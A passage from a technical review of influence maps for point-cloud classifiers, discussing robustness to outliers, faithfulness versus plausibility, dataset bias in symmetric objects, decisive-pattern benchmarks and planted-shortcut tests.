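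Other methods achieve similar accuracy without using influence. The DGCNN trained with RSMix reached 91.7% on scattered outliers with no filtering. EPiC, an earlier method by Levi and Gilboa, reached about 89.7%, judging by its reported corruption error. It combines predictions from many partial clouds, which it picks by random sampling, as local patches or along curves.

A test on unchanged networks would avoid the retraining problem. *Purge-Gate* (Yazdanpanah, Noori and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test with patch-based transformers. It compares each patch's token with the average token from the training data and discards the most unusual ones before the attention layers. This improves accuracy on corrupted clouds without changing the network's weights, so unusual patches can harm a network that hasn't been retrained. But the method selects patches by how unusual they are, not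 by influence, so it doesn't test whether an influence map would have identified them.

Outliers can also do harm that isn't attributed to them at the pooling stage. In DGCNN, an outlier may become one of the nearest neighbours of an ordinary point and distort that point's features. FBI then counts the distorted features as the ordinary point's influence. Ren and colleagues offer a related explanation for why PointNet++ copes better with scattered outliers. PointNet++ gathers neighbours within a fixed radius, and outliers are less likely to fall inside that radius than to be among the nearest neighbours.

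A variant of refocusing supports this account. Levi and Gilboa left the influential points in the input and removed their features just before pooling. DGCNN's mean corruption error was 0.818 with this variant and 0.688 with the full method. They explain that outliers left in the input can still contaminate other features. R therefore probably understates the harm that outliers do in networks that mix neighbours.

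### Detecting trouble and explaining a decision

A score can detect outliers as long as it ranks them above ordinary points, for whatever reason. Statistical outlier removal, a standard cleaning method, flags points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, without using a classifier. In a preliminary test, Levi and Gilboa compared this method with a detector based on a score like FBI. Their detector flagged every point whose total feature size was above the cloud's average. On clusters added near the surface, it was more precise than statistical outlier removal when both methods found the same share of the added points.

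Even a perfect detector wouldn't explain why a network mistook a chair for a piano, because an FBI map isn't tied to any class. An engineer can still use the map to decide where to look, then remove the bright points and run the same network again to test whether they mattered to the label.

A warning based on focus alone is likely to raise false alarms. Levi and Gilboa found that focus also varies with an object's shape, even on clean data. On ScanObjectNN, focus was higher for objects with background than for those without it, but background can be useful evidence, like the desk under a laptop.

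A check that flags concentrated influence could also miss some corruptions in transformers. Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue mathematically that when noise dominates the tokens, their attention scores approach zero, so each token draws almost equally on all the others. A map based on attention would then become more even rather than more concentrated. Their argument assumes that very noisy tokens point in random directions, which may not be true of real outliers.

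### Small changes that alter the map but not the label

The corruptions discussed so far often change the predicted label. Maps are harder to trust when they change but the label stays the same. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based maps, describes experiments in which researchers deliberately altered inputs to produce this effect. It also cites work that attributes the effect to the networks, for instance their jagged decision boundaries, rather than to the methods that produce the maps. No published study seems to have deliberately searched for such alterations to point clouds.

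Max-pooling directly causes some of the fragility in influence maps. In the toy cup, the handle points A and B have values of 0.90 and 0.89 in the first channel. If a slight movement raises B to 0.91, the score for "cup" rises from 2.50 to 2.52 and the label stays the same. But B now supplies the channel's maximum, so the channel count and the gradient drop to zero at A and become positive at B. Because both points lie on the handle, this matters little if the goal is only to show that the handle is important, but it matters a great deal for ranking individual points.

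Such a movement barely changes FBI, but a larger one can make it misleading. If B moved to the location of point E, which has large features but wins no channel, B would become the brightest point on the map, though none of the network's outputs would change.

Two studies altered point clouds without trying to fool the map. Ahmadi and colleagues added a ball of 30 points to an airplane at various places and compared the most important clusters before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of clusters two sets share by the number that appear in either. The mean over ten altered airplanes was 0.78 for both LIME and SMILE. If each set held six clusters, fewer than one in six would have changed on average. The tail and wings usually remained important, but sometimes the ball became the top feature, which Ahmadi and colleagues attribute to its closeness to important parts.

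They define stability for changes that leave the prediction the same, but they don't report whether the prediction stayed the same here. If the ball changed the classifier's output, a map that highlights the ball could be right. Some of the variation may also come from the method, since LIME and SMILE use random samples and adding points can change how the cloud divides into clusters. Repeating the procedure on the unaltered airplane would show how much the maps vary without the ball.

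Mulawade and colleagues added noise to objects and scored the influence of recognisable parts, such as wings. The scores stayed similar at 5% noise and varied only slightly up to 10%. Above 10%, the maps were wrong because the separate network that divides objects into parts made mistakes. A change in the map at high noise levels may therefore come from that network rather than the classifier.

Moving a single point can change the label a point-cloud classifier assigns. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) used integrated gradients to find the highest-scoring point of each correctly classified object, then searched for a new position for that point that would change the label. This succeeded for 98.7% of the objects on PointNet and 90.9% on DGCNN.

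On PointNet, the point moved 0.85 on average, which is large for an object that fits inside a sphere of radius 1, so it probably became an outlier. The success rate also doesn't confirm that integrated gradients had found the most important point. In PointNet without alignment networks, a point's features depend only on its final position, so moving a different point to the same place might have worked nearly as well. The same kind of search could test the maps by looking for the smallest movement that changes the ranking of an object's parts while keeping the label and its score almost constant.

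## What would count as the right place to look

Nobody has a list of the points that a trained network uses to classify a shape in ModelNet40, or of the points that ought to decide whether the shape is a cup. Either list would make an influence map easy to judge. Without them, people tend to judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

Levi and Gilboa do this when they compare FBI with critical points. They take the bright handle of a cup as a sign that FBI ranks points by "semantic meaning". Critical points on the less prominent parts, they add, look almost random. But a person can admire a bright handle without knowing whether the network used it:

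| | Map highlights the handle | Map highlights the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the handle | faithful, looks right | unfaithful, looks wrong |
| Network uses the wall | unfaithful, looks right | faithful, looks wrong |

A viewer can see whether a map highlights the parts a person would expect, such as handles, but not whether the network relies on those parts. An explanation is most useful when the network relies on something unexpected and the map shows it, but anyone who prefers maps that highlight handles would reject that map.

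### Wanting both

A bright handle on an influence map is plausible whether or not it is faithful. These terms are usually defined following Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions and adds that a proper check must be able to refute an explanation. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) passes on a warning that making plausibility a criterion of good explanations might encourage deception.

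Li and colleagues nevertheless want both, partly for a practical reason. DGCNN confused plants with flower pots, and they trace one such error to the pot. An engineer can act on that, for example by collecting more examples of plants in pots. An explanation that highlighted 200 scattered points would be much harder to act on, even if the network had used exactly those points.

Redundancy is a better reason to prefer recognisable parts. In the toy cup example, the network still outputs "cup" when given only A, only B, or both. If several sets of points are equally sufficient, the explanation may as well show the one a person can name, which here is the handle. This doesn't make the explanation less faithful, as long as recognisability only breaks ties between sets that the network treats alike.

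In practice, faithfulness and readability can conflict. Deleting the points that LIME selected with 1,000 queries lowered DGCNN's accuracy far more than deleting those InfoCons selected, but Li and colleagues found LIME's points hard to interpret. If their deletion test is even a rough measure of faithfulness, LIME's map was the most faithful in the comparison and among the least readable.

A tidy influence map can also hide unexpected behaviour in the model. *Interpretable Affordance Detection on 3D Point Clouds with Probabilistic Prototypes* (2025) describes a network that predicts what people can do with an object, such as sit on it. For one thin-bladed object, the prediction was correct but the activation was concentrated on a single point, whereas a person would expect it to run along the whole edge. The paper suggests that the network may encode the border of a thin blade very differently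 from its centre, or that training hadn't finished. Either would be worth knowing, and a method biased towards complete edges would have hidden it.

The method of Mulawade and colleagues always produces tidy maps because it scores whole parts. If the classifier used only the front left corner of a chair's seat, the map would still colour the entire seat.

### Should a symmetric bottle have a symmetric map?

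Levi and Gilboa have an argument that seems to do without either list. ModelNet40 has no backgrounds that could expose a shortcut, a cue that happens to go with a label in the training data. But it does contain symmetric objects, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A bottle is the same on every side.
2. Its influence map should therefore be the same on every side.
3. A DGCNN trained on labels favours the front of the bottle, while versions trained without labels do not.
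4. So the labelled dataset may have taught the network a bias.

They suggest, for example, that most cups in the dataset might have handles at the front, so the network learned to concentrate on that region.

The first premise is close enough to true. A cloud of 1,024 random points is never perfectly even, but random unevenness would favour a different side each time, yet the other bottles shown also have brighter fronts.

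The second premise is true of a network whose output never changes when an object is turned about its vertical axis. Turning an ideal bottle this way gives back the same bottle, so no side can matter more than another. But DGCNN isn't invariant in this way. It receives coordinates, which distinguish front from back even on a symmetric bottle. Suppose one channel records how far forward a point lies. On a bottle with a radius of 0.3, the frontmost point supplies the maximum of 0.3 and the other points contribute nothing, so all the influence through that channel is assigned to the front.

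Some asymmetry can arise without any training data. In a PointNet with a single layer of 1,024 channels, whose weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the front and back of a bottle at its middle height will typically differ in FBI by about 8%, because the random channels don't cancel exactly. DGCNN has more layers, so the difference could be quite different there. Levi and Gilboa show their result as coloured pictures without measuring the asymmetry, so we can't tell whether it exceeds what an untrained DGCNN would produce.

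Favouring one side of a symmetric object, such as a bottle, may even help a trained network distinguish it from asymmetric ones. If most cups in the training data have handles at the front, checking there for a handle is an efficient way to tell cups from bottles, and the absence of one is evidence for "bottle". Whether the network should work this way depends on where it will be used, since the check would fail on cups that face the other way.

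The comparison in the third premise changes the training task as well as removing the labels. The versions without labels were trained with two self-supervised methods. OcCo trains a network to fill in parts of an object hidden from a camera, and CrossPoint trains it to match point clouds with images. If OcCo's camera views come from all around the object, every side is sometimes hidden, so the task itself encourages features of similar size on every side. The FBI maps of these networks show that the features are about equally large on every side, but the maps can't explain a classification because the networks hadn't learned to name bottles.

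Training on labelled data with WolfMix, which deforms training shapes and mixes pairs of them, reduced the asymmetry but didn't remove it. This result is consistent with a bias in the dataset, but also with any other cause that more varied training weakens.

Work on images gives the general idea some support. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) compared networks trained on real medical images with networks trained on copies that contained artificial shortcuts. The integrated-gradient maps were similar in both cases for CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, but much less consistent for ordinary image networks. The researchers had added those shortcuts themselves, but nobody has shown that ModelNet40 contains the shortcut that would explain the bottle.

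### Confirming the bias

*Seeing Why* (2026) goes further by checking an image classifier's maps against a measurement that didn't depend on them. The maps placed the evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the picture. The researchers then measured the brightness of the 2,644 training pictures. The top row of the leopard pictures had a mean brightness of 54, compared with 92 one row lower and 168 in the top row for the other classes. This supported the suspicion that the maps had raised.

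For the bottle, the equivalent measurement is a count of which way the handles of the training cups point. Levi and Gilboa report no such count. Even if nearly all the handles were at the front, this would show only that the shortcut was available, not that the network had learned it. Turning the test cups around and measuring the loss of accuracy would help show whether it had.

A more conclusive test would be to turn every training object by 90° about its vertical axis, train several new networks on the turned objects, and give them the original bottle, which looks the same when turned. If the dataset causes the asymmetry, the bright side should move by 90° too, whereas if random starting weights cause it, the asymmetry should vary from one network to the next.

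A simpler question to settle first is whether the classifier relies on the front at all. Deleting the front third of many bottles, and separately the back third, would show whether the front affects the label more.

### Sensitive and decisive patterns

Some scientific point clouds come with one of the two missing lists. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, used four such datasets to test influence maps. Their decisive pattern is the subset of points that fixes the correct label by the nature of the task, whatever the model. Their sensitive pattern is the subset that most affects a particular model. For a cloud C, a network f and a subset C_s of limited size, it is

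$$\arg\max_{C_s}\;|f(C)-f(C\setminus C_s)|-|f(C)-f(C_s)| .$$

The first term is large for a necessary subset, and the second is small for a sufficient one.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Decisive points |
|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | whether a particle collision contains a decay into two muons | detector hits from those muons |
| Tau3Mu | whether a tau particle decayed into three muons | detector hits from those muons |
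| SynMol | a molecular property that depends on two chemical groups | atoms in those groups |
| PLBind | whether a protein and a drug-like molecule bind strongly | amino acids near the binding site |

In the two physics datasets, the decisive points make the label true by definition, but this is true of few everyday objects. A cup without a handle is still a cup, and people label shapes after looking at the whole object, so "cup" may have no single decisive pattern. Some physics examples also have no decisive points. A collision without the decay contains no hits from the decay's muons, so its label depends on their absence, and no set of points could be the right one to highlight.

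Zhu and colleagues tested 13 methods on three types of network: DGCNN, Point Transformer and EGNN, a network designed to respect rotations. They trained each with ten random seeds per dataset. Eight methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a network after training. They include integrated gradients; GNNLRP, which passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer; and SubgraphX, which searches for the most influential subset. The other five are self-interpretable, meaning they add a component that scores the points and train it together with the network. The two slowest post-hoc methods ran on only two of the datasets, because SubgraphX would have needed more than 72 hours for one seed on Tau3Mu.

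Each method got two marks out of 100. Its fidelity combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity− over selections of 20% to 90% of the points. A fidelity of 50 means that deleting the top points costs as much accuracy as keeping only those points. Its agreement is the chance that a random decisive point ranks above a random other point, so 50 is what guessing would achieve. (PLBind uses the share of decisive points among the top 20 instead.) These are some of the results for ActsTrack with EGNN:

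| Method | Type | Fidelity | Agreement with the true tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | post-hoc | 93.55 | 69.38 |
| GNNLRP | post-hoc | 93.41 | 86.01 |
| SubgraphX | post-hoc | 92.00 | 62.93 |
| Integrated gradients | post-hoc | 79.22 | 68.78 |
| ASAP | self-interpretable | 92.20 | 81.03 |
| LRI-Gaussian | self-interpretable | 90.93 | 92.93 |

SubgraphX does very well on fidelity, but it ranks muon hits above other hits only somewhat more often than chance. These results are compatible because SubgraphX searches for points that change the network's answer, which are not necessarily the points that make the answer correct.

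The SubgraphX result is not enough to conclude that the networks ignored the muons. GNNLRP explained the same trained networks with slightly higher fidelity, and its agreement was 86.01. Two maps can therefore do about equally well on deletion and sufficiency but differ greatly in how well they pick out the true tracks. Redundancy may again be the reason, if several sets of hits can each sustain the prediction.

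LRI-Gaussian scores high in both columns. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* introduced it to detect points that carry information about the label. During training, it adds noise to the points' positions and learns how much each point can tolerate. Points that tolerate little noise get high scores. LRI-Gaussian had the best agreement in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and network.

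LRI-Gaussian's fidelity can't be compared with SubgraphX's, because the two methods explain different networks. LRI-Gaussian's own training shapes the network it explains. The datasets also come from the work that introduced LRI, and Miao helped write both papers, so a test on datasets from elsewhere would be more convincing.

### Is the map wrong, or the network?

When an influence map differs from the true tracks, either the map is unfaithful or the network relies on something else. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhu and colleagues treated the true decisive points as an influence map and measured its fidelity, which should have been high if the networks relied on those points.

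It generally scored badly on both datasets, SynMol and ActsTrack, and worse than the maps from the post-hoc methods. The tests covered 50 networks of each type per dataset, some up to 98% accurate. So a network can be right almost every time and still depend heavily on points that don't determine the label.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The true labels only mark points as decisive or not, so they don't rank the rest. If the decisive points make up less than a fifth of a cloud, even the smallest selection has to include other points chosen arbitrarily. Critical points had the same problem in the deletion tests.

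Zhu and colleagues also trained 150 networks of each type on each dataset, varying the training settings, and found that agreement tended to rise with accuracy. They conclude that looking for decisive patterns may be futile when no network can do the task well. However, high accuracy does not guarantee agreement, given the results for the networks with 98% accuracy.

### Ten networks, ten maps

Maps of accurate networks also varied greatly when only the random seed differed. Zhu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on what can be learned about the task from one network's map. To address this, they average the maps of ten networks, giving more weight to maps with higher fidelity. On average, this raised agreement by 13% on SynMol, 9% on ActsTrack, 7% on Tau3Mu and 8% on PLBind.

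These are relative gains, and a few unstable methods raise the averages. On SynMol with DGCNN, PGExplainer went from 49.56 to 94.69, a gain of 91%, but the median gain on SynMol is only about 7%. For SubgraphX on ActsTrack with EGNN, averaging raised agreement from 62.93 to 64.60, so differences between seeds explain little of its disagreement with the true tracks.

Averaging the maps can only remove what differs between the networks. If all ten learned the same shortcut, it would remain in the average, possibly more clearly than before. The average also describes none of the ten networks, so an engineer who has to explain one network's mistake needs that network's own map, although a physicist who wants to learn about muon decays may prefer the average.

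The figures above are from the study's 2024 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Towards unveiling sensitive and decisive patterns in explainable AI*. New post-hoc methods have appeared since. In *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed one for networks like EGNN because they found existing methods handle the positions of points poorly. Its results can't be used to place the new method in the older ranking.

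### Planting a shortcut

Everyday objects come with no list of the right places to look, but researchers can create one by adding an artificial cue to one class in the training data. They let the network learn the cue, then check whether a map finds it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with images, in which one network was trained on pictures of automobiles with a small white square in the corner and another on ordinary pictures.

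| Network | Accuracy without the square | Accuracy with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary pictures | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Before anyone looks at a map, the accuracies establish that the second network uses the square. This check is needed because a network might ignore a planted cue when the ordinary evidence is good enough. A faithful map should then leave the cue dark, but without the accuracies it would appear to have failed.

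On marked pictures, the highest score fell inside the white square 96% of the time with plain gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. For the network that had never learned to use the square as a cue, the figure was 0% with both methods. This control matters as much as the first result, because a method that highlights any white square would also have done well on the first network.

The results on unmarked pictures are harder to interpret because the peak was still often in the corner, 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for plain gradients, although there was no square. The textbook's explanation is that the network still relies on that location. This is possible, since a missing square counts against "automobile" much as a missing handle counts against "cup". But the map alone doesn't establish it, and one would have to change the corner of unmarked pictures and see whether the output changes.

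*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the strength of the shortcut. The researchers put a patch on some training pictures of dogs, then put the same patch on test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs grew, networks misclassified more of the patched ships as dogs, and more of the maps' highest scores fell inside the patch. A map whose scores in a cue rise and fall with the network's reliance on it is better evidence than a map that finds a single strong cue.

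One could add a cluster of 20 points beneath every chair in a point-cloud training set. If the trained network uses the cluster, it should classify tables as chairs when the same cluster is put under them. A second network could be trained on data with the cluster under objects of every class, which makes it useless as a cue. A faithful influence map should highlight the cluster for the first network but not for the second.

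FBI might well fail the second half of this test because it gives stray points high scores. A cue on the object itself would be fairer to FBI. Researchers could train one classifier on cups whose handles all face forward, which is the bias Levi and Gilboa suspect in ModelNet40, and a control classifier on cups whose handles face random directions.

Passing such a test would show that a map can find one kind of shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most attempts to use maps to find shortcuts assume that people can see the cue. If one class had slightly denser clouds than the others, the cue would be spread over the whole object, and the map would have no bright spot to notice. A method that finds every planted cluster could still miss this cue.

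### Classifiers built to show their evidence

One can build a network that scores its own points, rather than explain a finished one. *PointMask* (2020) adds a layer to PointNet that learns to hide points that have little effect on the prediction, partly to protect the network against biased training data. Other designs classify an object by its similarity to prototypes, which are learned examples that represent a class. *XSPLAIN* (2026) lists two such designs for point clouds, XPCC and Interpretable3D.

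De Vries, Naidoo and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable point cloud classification using multiple instance learning*, object that prototypes explain a class in general but don't score the points of an individual object. Their own design, PointMIL, keeps a feature vector for every point and replaces the usual pooling. In the version they recommend for interpretability, the output is

$$\hat Y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\hat y_i ,$$

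where ŷ_i contains the class scores that the network computes from point i's features, and a_i is an attention weight between 0 and 1. The class score is an average of one contribution per point. Nobody has to choose a reference input or delete anything to divide it up, and the contributions are specific to a class.

PointMIL also replaces each attention weight with the average over the point's nearest neighbours, which makes its maps smoother. This happens before the network computes its answer, so the network uses the smoothed weights. Smoothing a finished map for display would show weights the network did not use.

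The formula is exact for feature vectors but not for individual points, because the vectors in DGCNN or a transformer mix information from several points.

De Vries and colleagues tested PointMIL on IntrA, a set of scanned blood vessels from the brain. Some vessels have an aneurysm (an abnormal bulge), and annotations mark its location. The first number in each cell below measures how much more the predicted class score falls when the highest-scoring points are removed first than when random points are. Zero means no better than random. The second number measures agreement with the annotations and is at most 1. CLAIM is an older method that combines a point's features with the classifier's weights.

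| Score | PointNet | DGCNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCloud Saliency Maps | 0.579 / 0.243 | 0.916 / 0.248 | 6.518 / 0.320 |
| CLAIM | 0.967 / 0.187 | 6.033 / 0.480 | 14.023 / 0.593 |
| PointMIL, attention weights only | 0.005 / 0.222 | −0.031 / 0.223 | 14.541 / 0.539 |
| PointMIL, recommended version | 0.741 / 0.208 | 4.828 / 0.467 | 16.305 / 0.610 |

Deleting the points with the highest attention weights did no more harm to PointNet and DGCNN than deleting random points. The networks in this test multiplied each point's features by its attention weight and averaged the results before classifying. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 10 counts for more than a weight of 1 on a vector of length 2, so the weight alone can be a poor guide to a point's influence, even though the network uses it to compute its answer.

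The recommended version did better, but CLAIM beat it in both respects on DGCNN. PointMIL did better on the transformer. Comparing the first numbers across columns is risky because they presumably depend on the scale of each network's class scores. Doubling all the scores would double these numbers without changing any labels.

PointMIL provides transparency with little or no loss of accuracy. With the transformer, it reached a mean class accuracy of 97.3% on IntrA, compared with 92.2% for the network its design is based on. On ModelNet40, the differences were under two percentage points in either direction.

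ModelNet40 has no annotations to check the maps against, and the maps are again praised for looking sensible. De Vries and colleagues report that PointMIL concentrated on the keys of a piano and the seat and legs of a chair. They support this with deletions: when they removed each object's top-ranked points, the network classified the piano as a night stand and the chair as a TV stand. The deleted points therefore mattered to the network, although a piano with a hole in it may also resemble a night stand for reasons unrelated to its keys.

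They also applied PointMIL to 1,500 cancer cells, some of them treated with one of two drugs. Nobody knows the decisive pattern in these cells, and the work aims to find it. For cells treated with blebbistatin, the maps highlighted long extensions, which fits the drug's known effect on the cell's ability to contract. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) recommends treating this kind of scientific explanation as a hypothesis for experts to test. That suits this case because biologists would learn nothing new from the maps if they rejected any that looked unfamiliar.

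*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks, a common kind of built-in explanation in graph networks is completely unfaithful. Such an explanation marks a minimal part of the input that identifies the class, while a faithful one has to include everything that could cause the prediction. In the toy cup, a map that marked only A would be minimal in this sense. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) examined two self-explaining networks and found that neither explained whole classes faithfully.

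The results of Zhu and colleagues show signs of the same problem. On PLBind with EGNN, 74.40% of LRI-Gaussian's top 20 points were in the binding site, the best result on that dataset. But its fidelity was only 54.97, so deleting its top points reduced accuracy only a little more than keeping only those points did. The built-in map highlighted the right place, but the network that produced it apparently depended on much more.

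They argue that networks trained with LRI rely more on decisive points, because post-hoc maps of those networks usually agree better with the truth. Their claim that this holds for every post-hoc method is too strong. On SynMol, PGExplainer's agreement fell from 71.63 for ordinary networks to 42.12 for those trained with LRI-Gaussian. On ActsTrack, integrated gradients improved from 66.28 to 74.50, but the built-in scores of the same networks reached 92.99. Either integrated gradients missed much of what these networks used, or the built-in scores marked decisive points on which the networks depended only weakly. Deleting the points that only the built-in map ranks highly would help distinguish these two explanations.
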